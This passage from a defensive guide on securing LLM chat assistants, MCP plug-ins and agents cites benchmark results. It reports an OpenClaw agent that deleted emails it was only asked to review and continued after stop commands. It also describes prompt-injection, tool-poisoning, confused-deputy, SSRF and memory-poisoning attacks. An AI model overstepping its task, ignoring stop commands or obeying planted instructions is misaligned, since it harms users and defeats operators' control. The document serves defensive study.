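OWASP's 2026 list of risks, as SC Media reports it, includes "hidden context exposure" but has no entry called system prompt leakage. The broader name makes sense because the context may also hold account details or notes that the user never sees, and a model can repeat those as easily as the system prompt.

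### Off-task use and the bill

Early prompt-centric applications were easy to turn to other purposes. *Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023), the HouYi study, broke 31 of 36 commercial applications. It tried to make each application do five things its developer hadn't intended: reveal its prompt, write program code, add a phrase to its answers, write spam and ask users for personal information.

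The figure of 31 vulnerable applications makes the danger look somewhat greater than it was. An application counted as vulnerable if any of the five attempts worked, and several targets were general chatbots, for which writing a sorting program on request is arguably normal behavior. The attacks extracted a prompt from only 13 of the 31, partly because some of the others didn't have one in the usual sense.

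Developers can learn more from the attacks that failed. In a pilot test by Liu and colleagues on ten applications, the attacks known at the time had little success. Some applications treated the user's text as material to analyse, others accepted only answers in a fixed format, and some timed out before a manipulated answer could appear. Of the five applications that also resisted the main attack, three used models specialised for one task, and one reworked the model's output several times before showing it. Hardly any of these features were there for security, but they can still limit misuse, since an application that displays only a product name and a star rating is hard to use for other tasks such as writing essays.

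Off-task use costs money because the operator pays for every token. Liu and colleagues estimated the possible loss for Parea, a free application that improved users' prompts:

90,000 tokens per minute × 1,440 minutes × $0.002 per 1,000 tokens = $259.20 per day

This is an upper estimate, since it assumes that abusers keep the application busy around the clock. Prices and the amount of text a model may process for one question have both changed since then. The web security company Invicti reports that OWASP's 2026 list now describes the problem as one of unequal costs, in which an attacker spends almost nothing to trigger an expensive computation. Models that write out long reasoning before they answer make this imbalance worse.

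A limit on the number of requests therefore isn't enough. Suppose the shop pays 2 euros per million input tokens and 10 euros per million output tokens. A normal question with the system prompt might take 1,500 tokens in and 200 out, which costs half a cent. If a visitor pastes in a long document and asks for a detailed commentary, the call might take 100,000 tokens in and 8,000 out. That costs 28 cents, or 56 times as much, but both calls count as one request.

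Long conversations have a similar effect, because the software sends the earlier messages again every time. If the system prompt has s tokens and each exchange adds t tokens, a conversation of n exchanges uses roughly

n × s + t × n(n + 1)/2 input tokens.

With s = 1,000 and t = 300, ten exchanges use 26,500 tokens and a hundred use about 1.6 million. The longer conversation has ten times as many exchanges but costs about sixty times as much, although some suppliers charge less for text they have recently processed.

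### Output that a browser or a database executes

The shop's chat page displays the model's answer as part of a web page. If the code inserts the answer as HTML, a script inside it will run in the reader's browser. This is cross-site scripting (XSS), one of the oldest vulnerabilities on the web.

This attack can harm people other than the attacker because the shop stores its conversations. If a visitor gets the model to include a script in an answer, the answer first appears only on the visitor's own screen. When an employee later opens the transcript in the staff dashboard, the script runs in the employee's browser and can do whatever the dashboard lets the employee do.

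Escaping stops the browser from running a script contained in the LLM's answer. Before displaying the answer, the code replaces characters that have a special meaning in HTML, so that "<" becomes "&lt;" and the browser shows the script as text. The code escapes every answer, so it doesn't need to recognise an attack. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* recommends escaping.

Databases need the same care. Suppose the model writes a short summary of each conversation, and the shop saves it. If the code pastes the summary into an SQL command, the shop has an ordinary SQL injection flaw, and even the apostrophe in "the customer's shoes" can break the command. A parameterised query prevents both problems.

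Escaping and parameterised queries both have gaps. Many chat windows convert the model's formatting marks into links and images, which can reintroduce content that escaping removed. Images are a particular risk because the browser fetches them automatically, and an image's address can carry text from the conversation to a stranger's server. A content security policy, which restricts where the browser may load content from, closes much of this gap. Parameterised queries help only when the model supplies a value. If the model writes the whole command, as in an application that lets users query a database in plain English, there is no separate value to protect. In OWASP's example, a user asks for a query that deletes every table, and the software runs it. A read-only database account would prevent this.

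These are old problems with known solutions. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) matches OWASP's ten LLM risks to entries in a standard catalogue of software weaknesses. Improper output handling corresponds to missing escaping, prompt leakage to information exposure, and runaway cost to resource exhaustion. Only misinformation has no counterpart, because software can produce a false statement without any flaw in its code.

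### False statements and who answers for them

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. It linked to the airline's bereavement page, where the policy ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the reduction afterwards, but the airline refused.

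British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided the case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in February 2024. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's answers. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the right answer by following the link. The tribunal replied that customers have no reason to check one part of a company's website against another. It found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to ensure that its chatbot was accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer. Air Canada had to pay 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

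Nobody attacked the chatbot, and it had no tools. It may not have used an LLM, since Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how it worked and ChatGPT came out only at the end of that month. The tribunal's reasoning would still apply to an LLM, because it concerns what the company published, not how the software produced it. The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts, so a company elsewhere can't be sure of the same result, though it would be unwise to plan on a better one.

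Moffatt's case differs from a well-known prank because he reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer. In 2023, a visitor told the sales chatbot of a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville to agree with anything the customer said. The chatbot then accepted an offer of one dollar for a new Chevrolet Tahoe and called the deal legally binding. Serpa and colleagues list the case as an example of a user overriding a developer's instructions. The prank embarrassed the dealership, and the vendor took the chatbot offline. But a customer who dictates an answer would struggle to show that he reasonably relied on it. A slightly wrong answer about return periods would probably cost the shop more than such a prank, because honest customers will believe it and the shop may give it to hundreds of them before anyone notices.

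### Controls for the shop's assistant, and what breaks them

The fixed-prompt assistant has the simplest security profile of the shop's four designs, but the earlier table leaves out a few details. The customer may paste in text that someone else wrote. The assistant has no access to orders, but the shop pays the model's supplier for each call. Its answers go to the staff dashboard as well as the customer's screen. The supplier may also replace the model.

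For this profile, a short list of controls is enough:

- The developer writes the system prompt as if the shop were going to publish it.
- Ordinary code decides what each visitor may see before it assembles the context.
- The software limits the length of questions, answers and conversations, and has a daily budget for each visitor and for the whole service. When the budget runs out, visitors get the normal help page.
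- The software escapes each answer wherever it appears, uses parameterised queries to store it, and allows links and images only from the shop's own site.
- For refunds, prices and guarantees, the page shows the official wording next to the model's answer. An employee runs a fixed set of test questions after every change to the policy, the prompt or the model.

None of these controls depends on the model detecting an attack. Some visitors will still get the assistant to write poems, and some answers will be wrong, but the shop can probably tolerate both.

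Three popular additions change this, even though the chat window looks the same. One is file uploads, which expose the model to text that the customer may not have written. For example, a customer who uploads a letter from a fraudulent seller and asks for advice unknowingly gives the model an attacker's text.

With web search, the model may read text written by anyone who can publish a web page. Search terms also leave the application and can contain details from the conversation. OWASP describes a similar case in which a tool summarises a web page containing a planted instruction, and the model's output sends private parts of the user's conversation to a server the attacker controls.

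Memory saves text from one conversation for use in later ones, so a single successful injection can persist. An instruction in a letter uploaded in March may still be in the context in June, when the customer mentions her new address. If all the shop's customers share one memory, one customer's text can also end up in another's context.

Spending limits and escaping work as well as before. Writing a system prompt that would be harmless if leaked helps much less, because the valuable text in the context now belongs to the customer, and the assistant would be useless to her without it.

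## Plug-ins and extensions

Some plug-ins add a tool to a model, such as a chatbot's web search, while others add a model to existing software. The main risk with an added tool comes from the company that supplies it, whereas the main risk with an added model comes from text that outsiders have written in the software.

ChatGPT plug-ins, which OpenAI introduced in March 2023, added tools to a model. Many developers now use MCP servers for this purpose, which are programs that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol. The application that contains the model, such as a chat program or a code editor, is the host, and it can connect to many servers at once. Agent skills, a newer form of extension, are folders of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads when a task requires them. The supplier of a skill therefore writes text that the model is supposed to follow.

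### What a supplier controls, from installation to result

Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner (2023), in *LLM Platform Security*, gave an early systematic account of plug-in risks. They examined 268 ChatGPT plug-ins from June 2023 by reading each one's description files and trying out the suspicious ones. They assumed that the platform, the plug-ins and the users might each attack the others, and they revised their list of possible attacks whenever a real plug-in suggested a new one or ruled one out. Many plug-ins had features that an attacker could use. They didn't claim that any supplier meant harm, since bugs and careless design could explain what they saw. They also judged OpenAI's rules for plug-ins insufficient and its review process weak.

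The shop's order plug-in, which another company supplies, shows where such features come in.

To install the plug-in, an employee finds it in a public directory and copies a block of settings, written by the supplier, into the host. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *When MCP Servers Attack* that a setting in this block can give the server access to the computer's entire disk, and that users may not understand it. If the server runs on the shop's own computer, its start-up code runs as soon as the host launches it, before the model has received anything. A remote server can't run code on the shop's computer this way, but its supplier sees everything the shop sends.

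After installation, the model chooses tools by the names, descriptions and parameters in its context, and it can't see their code. Tool poisoning means writing instructions for the model into a tool's description. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, a tool is described as a security check that must run after every other tool, so the model passes it the other tools' results. A supplier can also collect too much data without such instructions, for example by giving a restaurant-booking tool a parameter for health information and citing allergies as the reason. ChatGPT plug-ins had separate descriptions for the user and the model, so an employee who had read the user's description may not have seen the model's.

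Next, the shop authorises the plug-in by giving it a key to the order system. A supplier can request a key that allows changes when reading would be enough. A web-based MCP server also supplies the address where users log in, and a malicious supplier can supply a fake one. If criminals break into an honest supplier's systems, they may get all its customers' keys.

The supplier's code may do more than the tool's description says, such as keeping a copy of the data it receives. The platform can also add data to the call. According to Iqbal and colleagues, ChatGPT could send a plug-in the user's country and state even if the user hadn't mentioned them. MCP lets a server request text from the host's model, so a tool that claims to write poems can have that model write advertisements at the host operator's expense.

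Finally, the plug-in's result may contain a false delivery date or a new instruction for the model. Zhao and colleagues describe a flight-booking tool that books the right flight and then returns text containing an instruction to book a particular hotel as well. That text stays in the context and can influence later answers.

The supplier can change any of this after the shop has tested it. Security researchers call it a rug pull when an update replaces a harmless version with a malicious one.

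### The confused deputy

The order plug-in can do damage even if its supplier is honest, because the shop has given it a key to every order. If a customer types in the number of somebody else's order, the model outputs a tool call with that number. The plug-in checks only that its key is valid, so it returns the other customer's address.

*From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) describes a reported case in which a public chatbot looked up any order number without checking who had placed the order. The numbers followed a predictable pattern, so an outsider could work through them using only politely worded requests and collect other customers' email and delivery addresses. No component malfunctioned. The plug-in was a confused deputy because nothing in the request showed that the person asking had no right to see the order.

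The remedy is to use the customer's authority instead of the shop's. Ordinary code takes the customer's account from her login and adds it to the tool call, and the plug-in searches only that account's orders. The model can then output any order number without exposing other customers' orders. This is less convenient for customers, who have to log in or, if they ordered as guests, provide another form of proof, such as a code sent to their email address.

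Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian also tested a confused deputy using server-side request forgery, in which an outsider gets a server to send a request to an address the outsider can't reach. They built a mock concert-ticket site, TicketOracle, whose assistant has a single tool for fetching web addresses. The same machine ran an administration service that accepted requests only from that machine, so the assistant could contact it but an outsider couldn't. They deliberately left out any check on the addresses the tool fetched.

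In the four direct variants, the attacker used the chat to request an internal address in order to find running services, read user records or delete something. In one variant, the deletion produced no visible reply. In the indirect variant, the attacker hid the instruction in a concert review, and an innocent user later asked about that concert. In April 2026, the researchers tried each variant ten times on each of seven models. As a defence, they then added a list of permitted addresses to the system prompt, with an order to refuse all others.

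| Model | Direct attacks, no defence (of 40) | Indirect, no defence (of 10) | Indirect, with defence (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40 | 6 | 10 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 13 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the defence, every direct attack failed on every model. The indirect attack stopped working on GPT-oss but succeeded every time on Llama. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian conclude that the defence amplified the attack on Llama. That may be wrong, because the review in the defended test contained extra text claiming that the shop had extended the list of permitted addresses, which could explain the increase by itself. The ten attempts also took place in one conversation, so they aren't independent trials.

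The Llama result still shows the weakness of a list that exists only in the prompt, since later text can be worded as an amendment to it. A developer can avoid the problem by having the tool accept an event number instead of an address and letting ordinary code build the address. The two models that resisted every attack give some reason for optimism about newer models, although the researchers didn't try to adapt their attacks to those two.

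### How often attacks through MCP succeed

*MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models with 2,000 attack cases. The researchers made 405 malicious variants of 304 ordinary tools by changing their names, descriptions, parameters or results. They actually ran the tools, then checked whether each attack had achieved its goal, for example by seeing whether a file had changed. Attacks succeeded 40.35% of the time on average, with rates from 19.74% for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, to 60.94% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

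GPT-5 obeyed tool results that impersonated the user only 0.33% of the time, and those that faked an error message 1.31% of the time. But it obeyed instructions in a tool's description 48.85% of the time, and when a tool had a parameter for information the tool didn't need, GPT-5 filled it in 98.75% of the time. One likely reason is that the host in this benchmark puts tool descriptions into the system prompt. A model trained to rank instructions by source would then treat the supplier's text as the developer's.

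Requesting unneeded parameters was the most successful attack overall, with a 76.5% success rate. In the example that Zhang and colleagues give, the tool requests the name of the model, which is not secret. The result shows that models supply parameters without checking whether the tool needs them, but it probably overstates how readily they would disclose a password.

*MCP-SafetyBench* (Zong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on real MCP servers with longer tasks, such as analysing investments or managing a code repository. Each of the 245 tasks included one attack. Attack success ranged from 29.80% for Qwen3-235B to 48.16% for o4-mini. About three quarters of the attacks came from the server, and the rest changed the user's message or the host's internal messages. Changes inside the host succeeded about 82% of the time, but an attacker who can make them has already broken into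 the host, so that figure is little evidence about the security of plug-ins.

Among poisoned descriptions, those that redirected the model to a different tool succeeded about 71% of the time, while the other kinds averaged 19%. Adding a safety warning to the user's request lowered the overall success rate only from 39.88% to 38.65%. The warning reduced the success of credential theft and malicious code execution by about 21 percentage points each, but attacks using tools with names similar to trusted ones succeeded about 9 points more often. Warnings seem to help when a request looks dangerous, which is not the case when the model chooses between two similar tool names.

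Both teams found that models which completed more user tasks tended to be easier to attack, which makes sense because the attacker also needs the model to use tools competently. GPT-5 was a large exception in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, where it completed 84% of its tasks with a below-average attack success rate. In Zong and colleagues' benchmark, no model completed more than about 21% of the user tasks, so some attacks may have failed only because the model failed at the task before reaching them.

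Zhao and colleagues varied the host as well as the model. They built one malicious server for each of twelve kinds of attack and ran most of them 15 times on up to ten combinations of host and model. Six kinds of attack worked every time. Malicious start-up code was unsurprisingly one of them, since it runs without involving the model. Manipulated tool results were another. This doesn't necessarily contradict GPT-5's near-perfect resistance in the other benchmark, because GPT-5 wasn't among the models here and the tests measured different things. Zhao and colleagues report that the models passed malicious content on to the user, whereas Zhang and colleagues required the model to carry out an action.

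With GPT-4o, the poisoned tool description always worked in the open-source host fast-agent and never worked in the code editor Cursor. When the researchers ran fast-agent with Cursor's system prompt, the success rate fell to 6.7%. The other models still followed the poisoned description in Cursor at least 93% of the time, so developers can't assume that a prompt that protects one model will protect another.

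Most of the models in these three studies were at least a year old by October 2026, and newer ones may well do better. All three studies test what happens after a user has connected a malicious server, so they don't show how likely that is. Zhao and colleagues report more than 16,000 public MCP servers in August 2025, most of them by community developers, and say that the main directories had no robust auditing. They didn't measure what share of those servers was malicious.

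The share matters more as the shop adds servers. If a fraction q of servers is malicious and the shop picks k of them at random, the chance of getting at least one is

1 − (1 − q)^k

If one server in a thousand is malicious, an application that connects to ten randomly chosen servers has about a 1% chance of connecting to at least one malicious server. The chance rises to nearly 10% if one in a hundred is malicious. Choosing established suppliers would lower this risk.

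A non-malicious server can also have an ordinary bug. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a flaw that the security company Snyk reported in a server for managing Amazon cloud services. The server passed the model's text to a command line without checking it. An attacker could plant an instruction in a code file that a programmer's assistant would read, and the assistant's next tool call could then carry the attacker's command. The attacker didn't need access to the server, which might run only on the programmer's laptop.

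### How paths between plug-ins multiply

All the plug-ins connected to one model usually share its context, so text from one can affect how the model uses another. With n plug-ins, each can influence n − 1 others, which gives

n × (n − 1) ordered paths.

Each pair of plug-ins has two paths between them, one in each direction, because a courier's tracking note that triggers a refund is a different problem from a refund record that changes a tracking request. Three plug-ins therefore have 6 paths, ten have 90, and eleven have 110. A shop that reviews each of its eleven plug-ins separately may not examine any of those 110 paths.

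Suppose the shop connects plug-ins for courier tracking, orders and email. Someone plants an instruction in a tracking note, and the model follows it, looking up recent orders and using the email plug-in to send them to a stranger. All three plug-ins stayed within their permissions, since the courier plug-in only returned a note, the order plug-in only read orders and the email plug-in only sent an email.

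Zhang and colleagues tested a simpler chain, in which the first tool returned a claim that a second tool had replaced it, and the second tool then collected information it didn't need. This worked 53.75% of the time on average. The attacker controlled both tools, which made the attack easier to arrange than one through somebody else's plug-in.

The number of dangerous paths is usually smaller than n(n − 1). A path is dangerous only if it starts at a plug-in that can bring in hostile text and ends at one that can do harm. If four of the shop's ten plug-ins bring in text from outsiders and three others can send or change something, there are 4 × 3 = 12 paths to check. If the shop also distrusts its suppliers, any plug-in is a possible starting point, so each of those three can be reached from nine others, and the count rises to 3 × 9 = 27. Removing the ability to send or change anything from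 one of the three would cut it to 18.

### When the model is the plug-in

Companies use Grafana to display measurements from their servers and business systems. On April 7, 2026, researchers disclosed GrafanaGhost, an attack on the AI features that Grafana's makers had added to the software. An attacker plants an instruction in content that the AI features process, and their output makes Grafana load an image from the attacker's server. The request for the image carries company data. Grafana's makers acknowledged a patch the day after the disclosure. OWASP (2026) includes GrafanaGhost in a round-up of exploits from the beginning of the year.

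The software already loaded images before anyone added a model. Adding the model made this dangerous because outsiders' text could then affect which address an image was loaded from. Browser extensions and office add-ins have a similar security profile. An extension that summarises web pages may read a hostile page while the user is logged in to a bank in another tab, and the harm depends on whether the extension can use that login.

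Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Meets the Web*, studied ready-made chatbot plug-ins that small businesses install on their websites. They found 17 such products on 10,417 websites in August 2024 and on 17,474 by April 2025. They left out more expensive services such as Zendesk, which they consider less prone to security problems.

Eight of the 17 products, used on about 8,000 websites, had a basic flaw. The visitor's browser stored the conversation and sent it back with each new question, and the server didn't check whether the visitor had changed it. A visitor could therefore add messages that were never part of the conversation, including fake developer instructions. The software gave these the same marker as real developer instructions, which made it three to eight times easier to get the chatbot to do something unintended, such as writing program code. Keeping the conversation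 on the server fixes the flaw, and several of the other products already did this.

Fifteen of the products could automatically read a website's pages and use the text to answer questions, but they didn't separate the shop's own product descriptions from customers' reviews. In a random sample of shopping websites, about 13% had already exposed their chatbots to text written by outsiders in this way. Most of the products also didn't label the text as outside content when they passed it to the model.

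Kaya and colleagues measured the effect of these mistakes in controlled experiments. Injected instructions got the chatbot to do unauthorised tasks in 25% to 100% of cases when the software mixed up the sources, and in 0% to 25% when it labelled them correctly. A strict system prompt could block such tasks, but it gave limited protection against attackers who wanted the chatbot to call a tool with arguments they chose. This gap matters more as website owners connect their chatbots to order systems.

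Many owners don't seem to maintain these chatbots closely. Of 200 websites the researchers checked by hand, only 125 had a working chatbot. Thirteen had used up their OpenAI quota. The makers of the most popular plug-in released critical fixes after the researchers contacted them, but owners who haven't noticed that their chatbot is broken may not install them.

### What the controls cost

Isolation keeps plug-ins out of one another's context. *ACE* (Li, Mallick et al., 2025) describes an earlier system of this kind, IsolateGPT, in which each plug-in has its own separate model and a central hub plans the work and passes each part to the right plug-in. Ten plug-ins then have ten connections to the hub instead of 90 paths among themselves, and the hub can check what passes through. One drawback is that users have to approve exchanges between plug-ins. Li and colleagues warn that this causes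 fatigue in tasks with many steps, and a tired user will probably approve everything.

IsolateGPT also trusts the plug-ins' descriptions. Li and colleagues defeated it in three ways, two of which used malicious results and one a malicious description. Their own system, ACE, makes the plan before it consults any plug-in:

1. A model writes an abstract plan from the user's request alone, such as "find the order, then summarise its status".
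2. The software matches each step to an installed plug-in and checks the plan against rules about which data may go where.
3. The software carries out the plan, with barriers between the plug-ins. Their results can't add a step.

ACE stopped all the attacks in InjecAgent, a standard set of tests for indirect prompt injection, as well as the three new ones. Li and colleagues report that it remained useful for ordinary requests, but planning everything in advance must limit what it can do. The design suits tasks like looking up an order but works poorly for an assistant that has to read a complaint before deciding what to do next, because that decision depends on text the plan isn't allowed to follow. ACE also can't check whether a result is true, so a dishonest courier plug-in could still report that a lost parcel had arrived.

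A filter is easier to add to an existing system. Zhang and colleagues tested one called MCIP, which uses a second model to detect and block risky tool calls. It reduced the average attack success rate by 11.66 percentage points and the share of completed user tasks by 7.59. They combine the two in one score:

score = share of tasks completed × (1 − attack success rate)

On average, the score rose only from 33.70% to 34.88%. For GPT-5 it fell from 0.843 × 0.628 = 53.0% to 0.701 × 0.667 = 46.7%, because the filter blocked a lot of legitimate work and few attacks. The score weights security and usefulness equally, so a shop that could lose 500 euros to an attack and 2 euros to a failed request might still want the filter.

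Narrow permissions are the better use of effort for most shops. The order plug-in needs to read the status of one customer's order, so its key shouldn't give access to payment details or allow changes. This limits the damage whether the cause is a dishonest supplier, a confused deputy or a bug. Many systems offer only one key for everything, so the shop may have to write a small program in between that passes on only the permitted fields. Some requests will also fail, such as changing a delivery address, and an employee will have to handle them.

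Pinning a version means installing one exact release and refusing automatic updates. It protects against rug pulls, to which many setups are exposed. Zhao and colleagues note that an MCP server's settings can make the host fetch the latest release every time it starts. OWASP links a March 2026 breach at the AI data company Mercor to malicious versions of LiteLLM, an open-source tool for calling models. But a pinned version also keeps its bugs, so someone has to read about new releases and decide when to install them.

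Review could catch a malicious plug-in before installation, but automatic scanners aren't yet good at it. Zhao and colleagues generated 120 malicious MCP servers, ten for each kind of attack, and ran two scanners on them. mcp-scan caught four of the 120. It has to start a server to scan it, so malicious start-up code runs before the scan finishes. AI-Infra-Guard, which has a language model read the code, caught all ten servers with malicious start-up code, but only four of the ten with poisoned tool descriptions and two of the ten with manipulated results. The test included no harmless servers, so it doesn't measure how often either scanner raises false alarms.

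Each scan with AI-Infra-Guard cost about 50 cents and took around ten minutes. At that price, a directory could scan 16,000 servers for about $8,000 and could afford to repeat the scan for major updates. An employee who reads the tool descriptions before installing a plug-in would add something the scanners lack, and this would take perhaps an hour per plug-in.

Neither pinning nor code review works for a remote server, because the supplier can change the code on its own machines the day after the review, and the shop has nothing to compare it with. The host can store the tool descriptions and stop when they change, but it cannot check results this way because they differ every time. The shop has to rely on what it controls: the key it hands over, the data the host sends, and the checks its own code makes before acting on a result.

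## Agents

Unlike the order plug-in, the shop's refund agent has no fixed sequence of steps, so it can handle unexpected emails. However, a sentence in an email can also lead the agent to take actions that nobody planned.

### From goal to stop

When a customer writes that her lamp arrived broken, the agent works roughly like this.

1. The goal comes from the shop's standing instructions, which tell the model to answer support emails and refund customers who qualify. The software adds the new email to the context.
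2. The model writes a plan, such as finding the order, checking the return policy, and then paying or declining. Some agents skip this step and produce only the next action.
3. The model outputs a tool call, and the software runs it and adds the result, called an observation, to the context.
4. The software calls the model again with everything gathered so far. The model outputs the next tool call, which may follow the plan or depart from it, and the cycle repeats.
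5. The loop stops when the model outputs a final message instead of a tool call. The software should also stop it after a fixed number of steps, because the model may never produce that message.

In *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026) add memory to this description. By their definition, an agent also updates its stored state after it acts, so one task can affect the next.

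### What the loop adds to a single tool call

Every observation can carry instructions. To handle the lamp email, the agent might read the email, the order record, the courier's tracking note and the payment service's reply, and outsiders can write to at least three of these. An instruction planted in an order record could distort one reply in the plug-in design, but in the agent it can trigger another tool call, whose result may contain a further instruction.

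Text that an agent reads early in a task can change what it does later. In *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built a fake product page that asked for credit card details. A commercial web agent given the page's address directly didn't enter the test card in any of ten trials, but it gave up private data in all ten when it reached the page through a Reddit post. They attribute the difference to the agent's trust in a well-known platform. However, the post also told the agent to complete the request on the linked site, so the test doesn't separate the platform's effect from the instruction's.

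Ordinary mistakes carry forward too. If each step is right 98% of the time and nothing corrects a mistake, a 7-step task comes out right 87% of the time (0.98^7) and a 20-step task 67% of the time. Real agents may do better because the model observes error messages and can respond to them. Some agents also have the model criticise and revise its own work. Wibowo and Polyzos (2025), in *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*, warn that an attacker can steer the revision with text disguised as criticism, such as a comment that a plan is too cautious.

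Long tasks create another problem, since a model can process only a limited amount of text. When the context fills up, the software has to cut or summarise the older parts, which may include the developer's safety instructions. According to Wibowo and Polyzos, an attacker can cause this by sending a lot of harmless text before the malicious request. The software can avoid losing the developer's instructions by including them in every call to the model.

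An agent's memory, like the chatbot's, can carry an attack into later sessions. Suppose the refund agent keeps notes on how it handled past cases. An attacker's email leads it to save a note saying that customers from a certain company don't need to return damaged goods. Weeks later, someone from that company asks for a refund, the software retrieves the note, and the model treats it as a record of the shop's past cases. The email that caused this memory poisoning may no longer be in the context, so an employee who reads only the later conversation won't find an attack in it.

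Wibowo and Polyzos recommend treating every memory store as a trust boundary and checking what goes in and what comes out. The shop could do this by saving only facts in fixed fields, such as "refund paid" and a date, along with their source. Employees would write the refund rules, and the agent wouldn't have permission to change them. The agent would then learn less from experience, which is a drawback if customers keep reporting the same unexpected fault.

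Finally, some actions are hard or impossible to undo. The shop can correct a wrong answer in a chat, but it can't recall an email that contains another customer's address. It can make some actions reversible, for example by moving messages to a folder for 30 days instead of deleting them, or by holding refunds for an hour before sending them.

### Excessive agency in the refund agent

The refund agent could have all three forms of excessive agency, with too many functions, too many permissions and too much autonomy:

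- Its email tool can delete messages, although the task only requires reading and replying. The shop can remove this function.
- It needs the refund function, but its key to the payment service also permits payments to any bank account. A narrower permission would return money only to the card that paid for the order.
- It can pay a 500-euro refund without anyone looking at the case, which is too much autonomy. Ordinary code can hold large refunds until an employee approves them.

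Each correction addresses a different failure. An agent without a delete function can still pay the wrong person, and one that can send money only to the original card can still refund an order that doesn't qualify.

Researchers have paid much less attention to agents' actions than to hostile input. Hossain and colleagues reviewed 85 papers on agent security from 2023 to 2025. About 66% dealt mainly with the agent's input, such as prompt injection, and only 4.7% with its actions, such as tool misuse and code injection. They gave each paper one main category, so some papers on prompt injection may also discuss harmful actions. They counted 3.9 papers on attacks for every paper on defences.

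### Harm without an attacker: the OpenClaw inbox

In February 2026, an AI security researcher at Meta asked OpenClaw, a personal AI agent, to review an email inbox and suggest what to delete or archive. The agent instead began deleting messages, and it continued after the researcher sent stop commands from a phone. OWASP's *GenAI Exploit Round-up Report Q1 2026* (2026) states that no outside attacker took part and attributes the incident to weak confirmation and poor alignment.

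An agent doesn't need a delete function to make suggestions, and removing it would have helped. A defence against prompt injection would have made no difference, because nobody had injected anything. As with the order plug-in's key, limits on functions and permissions work regardless of what causes the harmful tool call.

OWASP recommends explicit confirmation before destructive actions, staged or reversible deletion, and a guaranteed emergency stop. A stop command sent to the agent as a chat message is just text in the model's context, so a guaranteed stop has to work outside the model, for example by ending the program or revoking the agent's access to the mailbox. One incident can't show how often agents fail this way, but it shows that even a security specialist can give an agent too much access.

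### Harm by an attacker: AgentDojo and later tests

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built what became the standard test of prompt injection against agents. It simulates an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each has user tasks, such as paying a bill, and injection tasks, such as sending money to the attacker. The test pairs every user task with every injection task in the same environment:

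40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629 cases.

In each case, the attacker's text sits in data that an outsider could plausibly write and that the agent must read for its task. Ordinary code then checks the environment, for example to see whether money has moved. The researchers didn't use a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge. They measured how many tasks the agent solved without an attack, how many it solved under attack without harmful side effects, and how often the attacker succeeded.

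In 2024, GPT-4o solved 69% of the tasks without an attack and 50% under attack. Its attack success rate is 47.7% in one of the paper's tables and 57.7% in another. As in the later MCP tests, more capable models were generally easier to attack. Command R+ solved 25% of the tasks and carried out the attacker's goal in about 1% of cases. Claude 3 Opus was an exception, solving 67% of the tasks with an attack success rate of 11%.

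Against GPT-4o, the attack success rate ranged from under 4% to about 58%, depending on which of four wordings the attacker used. Success rates also varied widely by environment, reaching 92% in Slack, where outsiders controlled much of the text the agent read. Attacks never succeeded on one travel task that required two separate malicious actions.

A detector that stopped the agent when it found an injection reduced attack success to about 8%, but the agent then solved only 21% of its tasks under attack. A tool filter reduced attack success to 7.5%, and the agent solved 56% of its tasks under attack. With the filter, the model chose the tools it needed before reading any outside data, and the software disabled the others. But in 17% of the cases, the tools needed for the user's task were also sufficient for the attack. This would often be true for the refund agent, since it can't pay honest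 customers without the refund tool.

AgentDojo is still in use. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) runs it on 13 models from six providers, and *StepGuard* (2026) uses it to test a second model that checks each tool call before the software executes it.

Unlike fixed tests, public competitions expose agents to people who revise their attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3% of the time. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some attack strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several model families.

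These rates look much better than GPT-4o's in 2024, but the two tests measure different things. AgentDojo repeated an attack that its developers already knew to be effective, while many of the competition's attempts were probably failed experiments. The models have improved, but the figures don't show by how much. Newer models may do better still. Gray Swan, an AI security company, has continued to hold such competitions, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The scenarios involve irreversible harm, including data destruction and unintended payments.

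### What a 1% success rate means over many attempts

The earlier estimate gave the refund agent a 63% chance of at least one successful attack from 100 hostile texts. That figure assumes that each text succeeds with probability 1%, independently of the others:

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

The chance passes 50% at the 69th text. With a success rate of 0.5%, the lowest in the competition, the chance would still be 39% after 100 texts.

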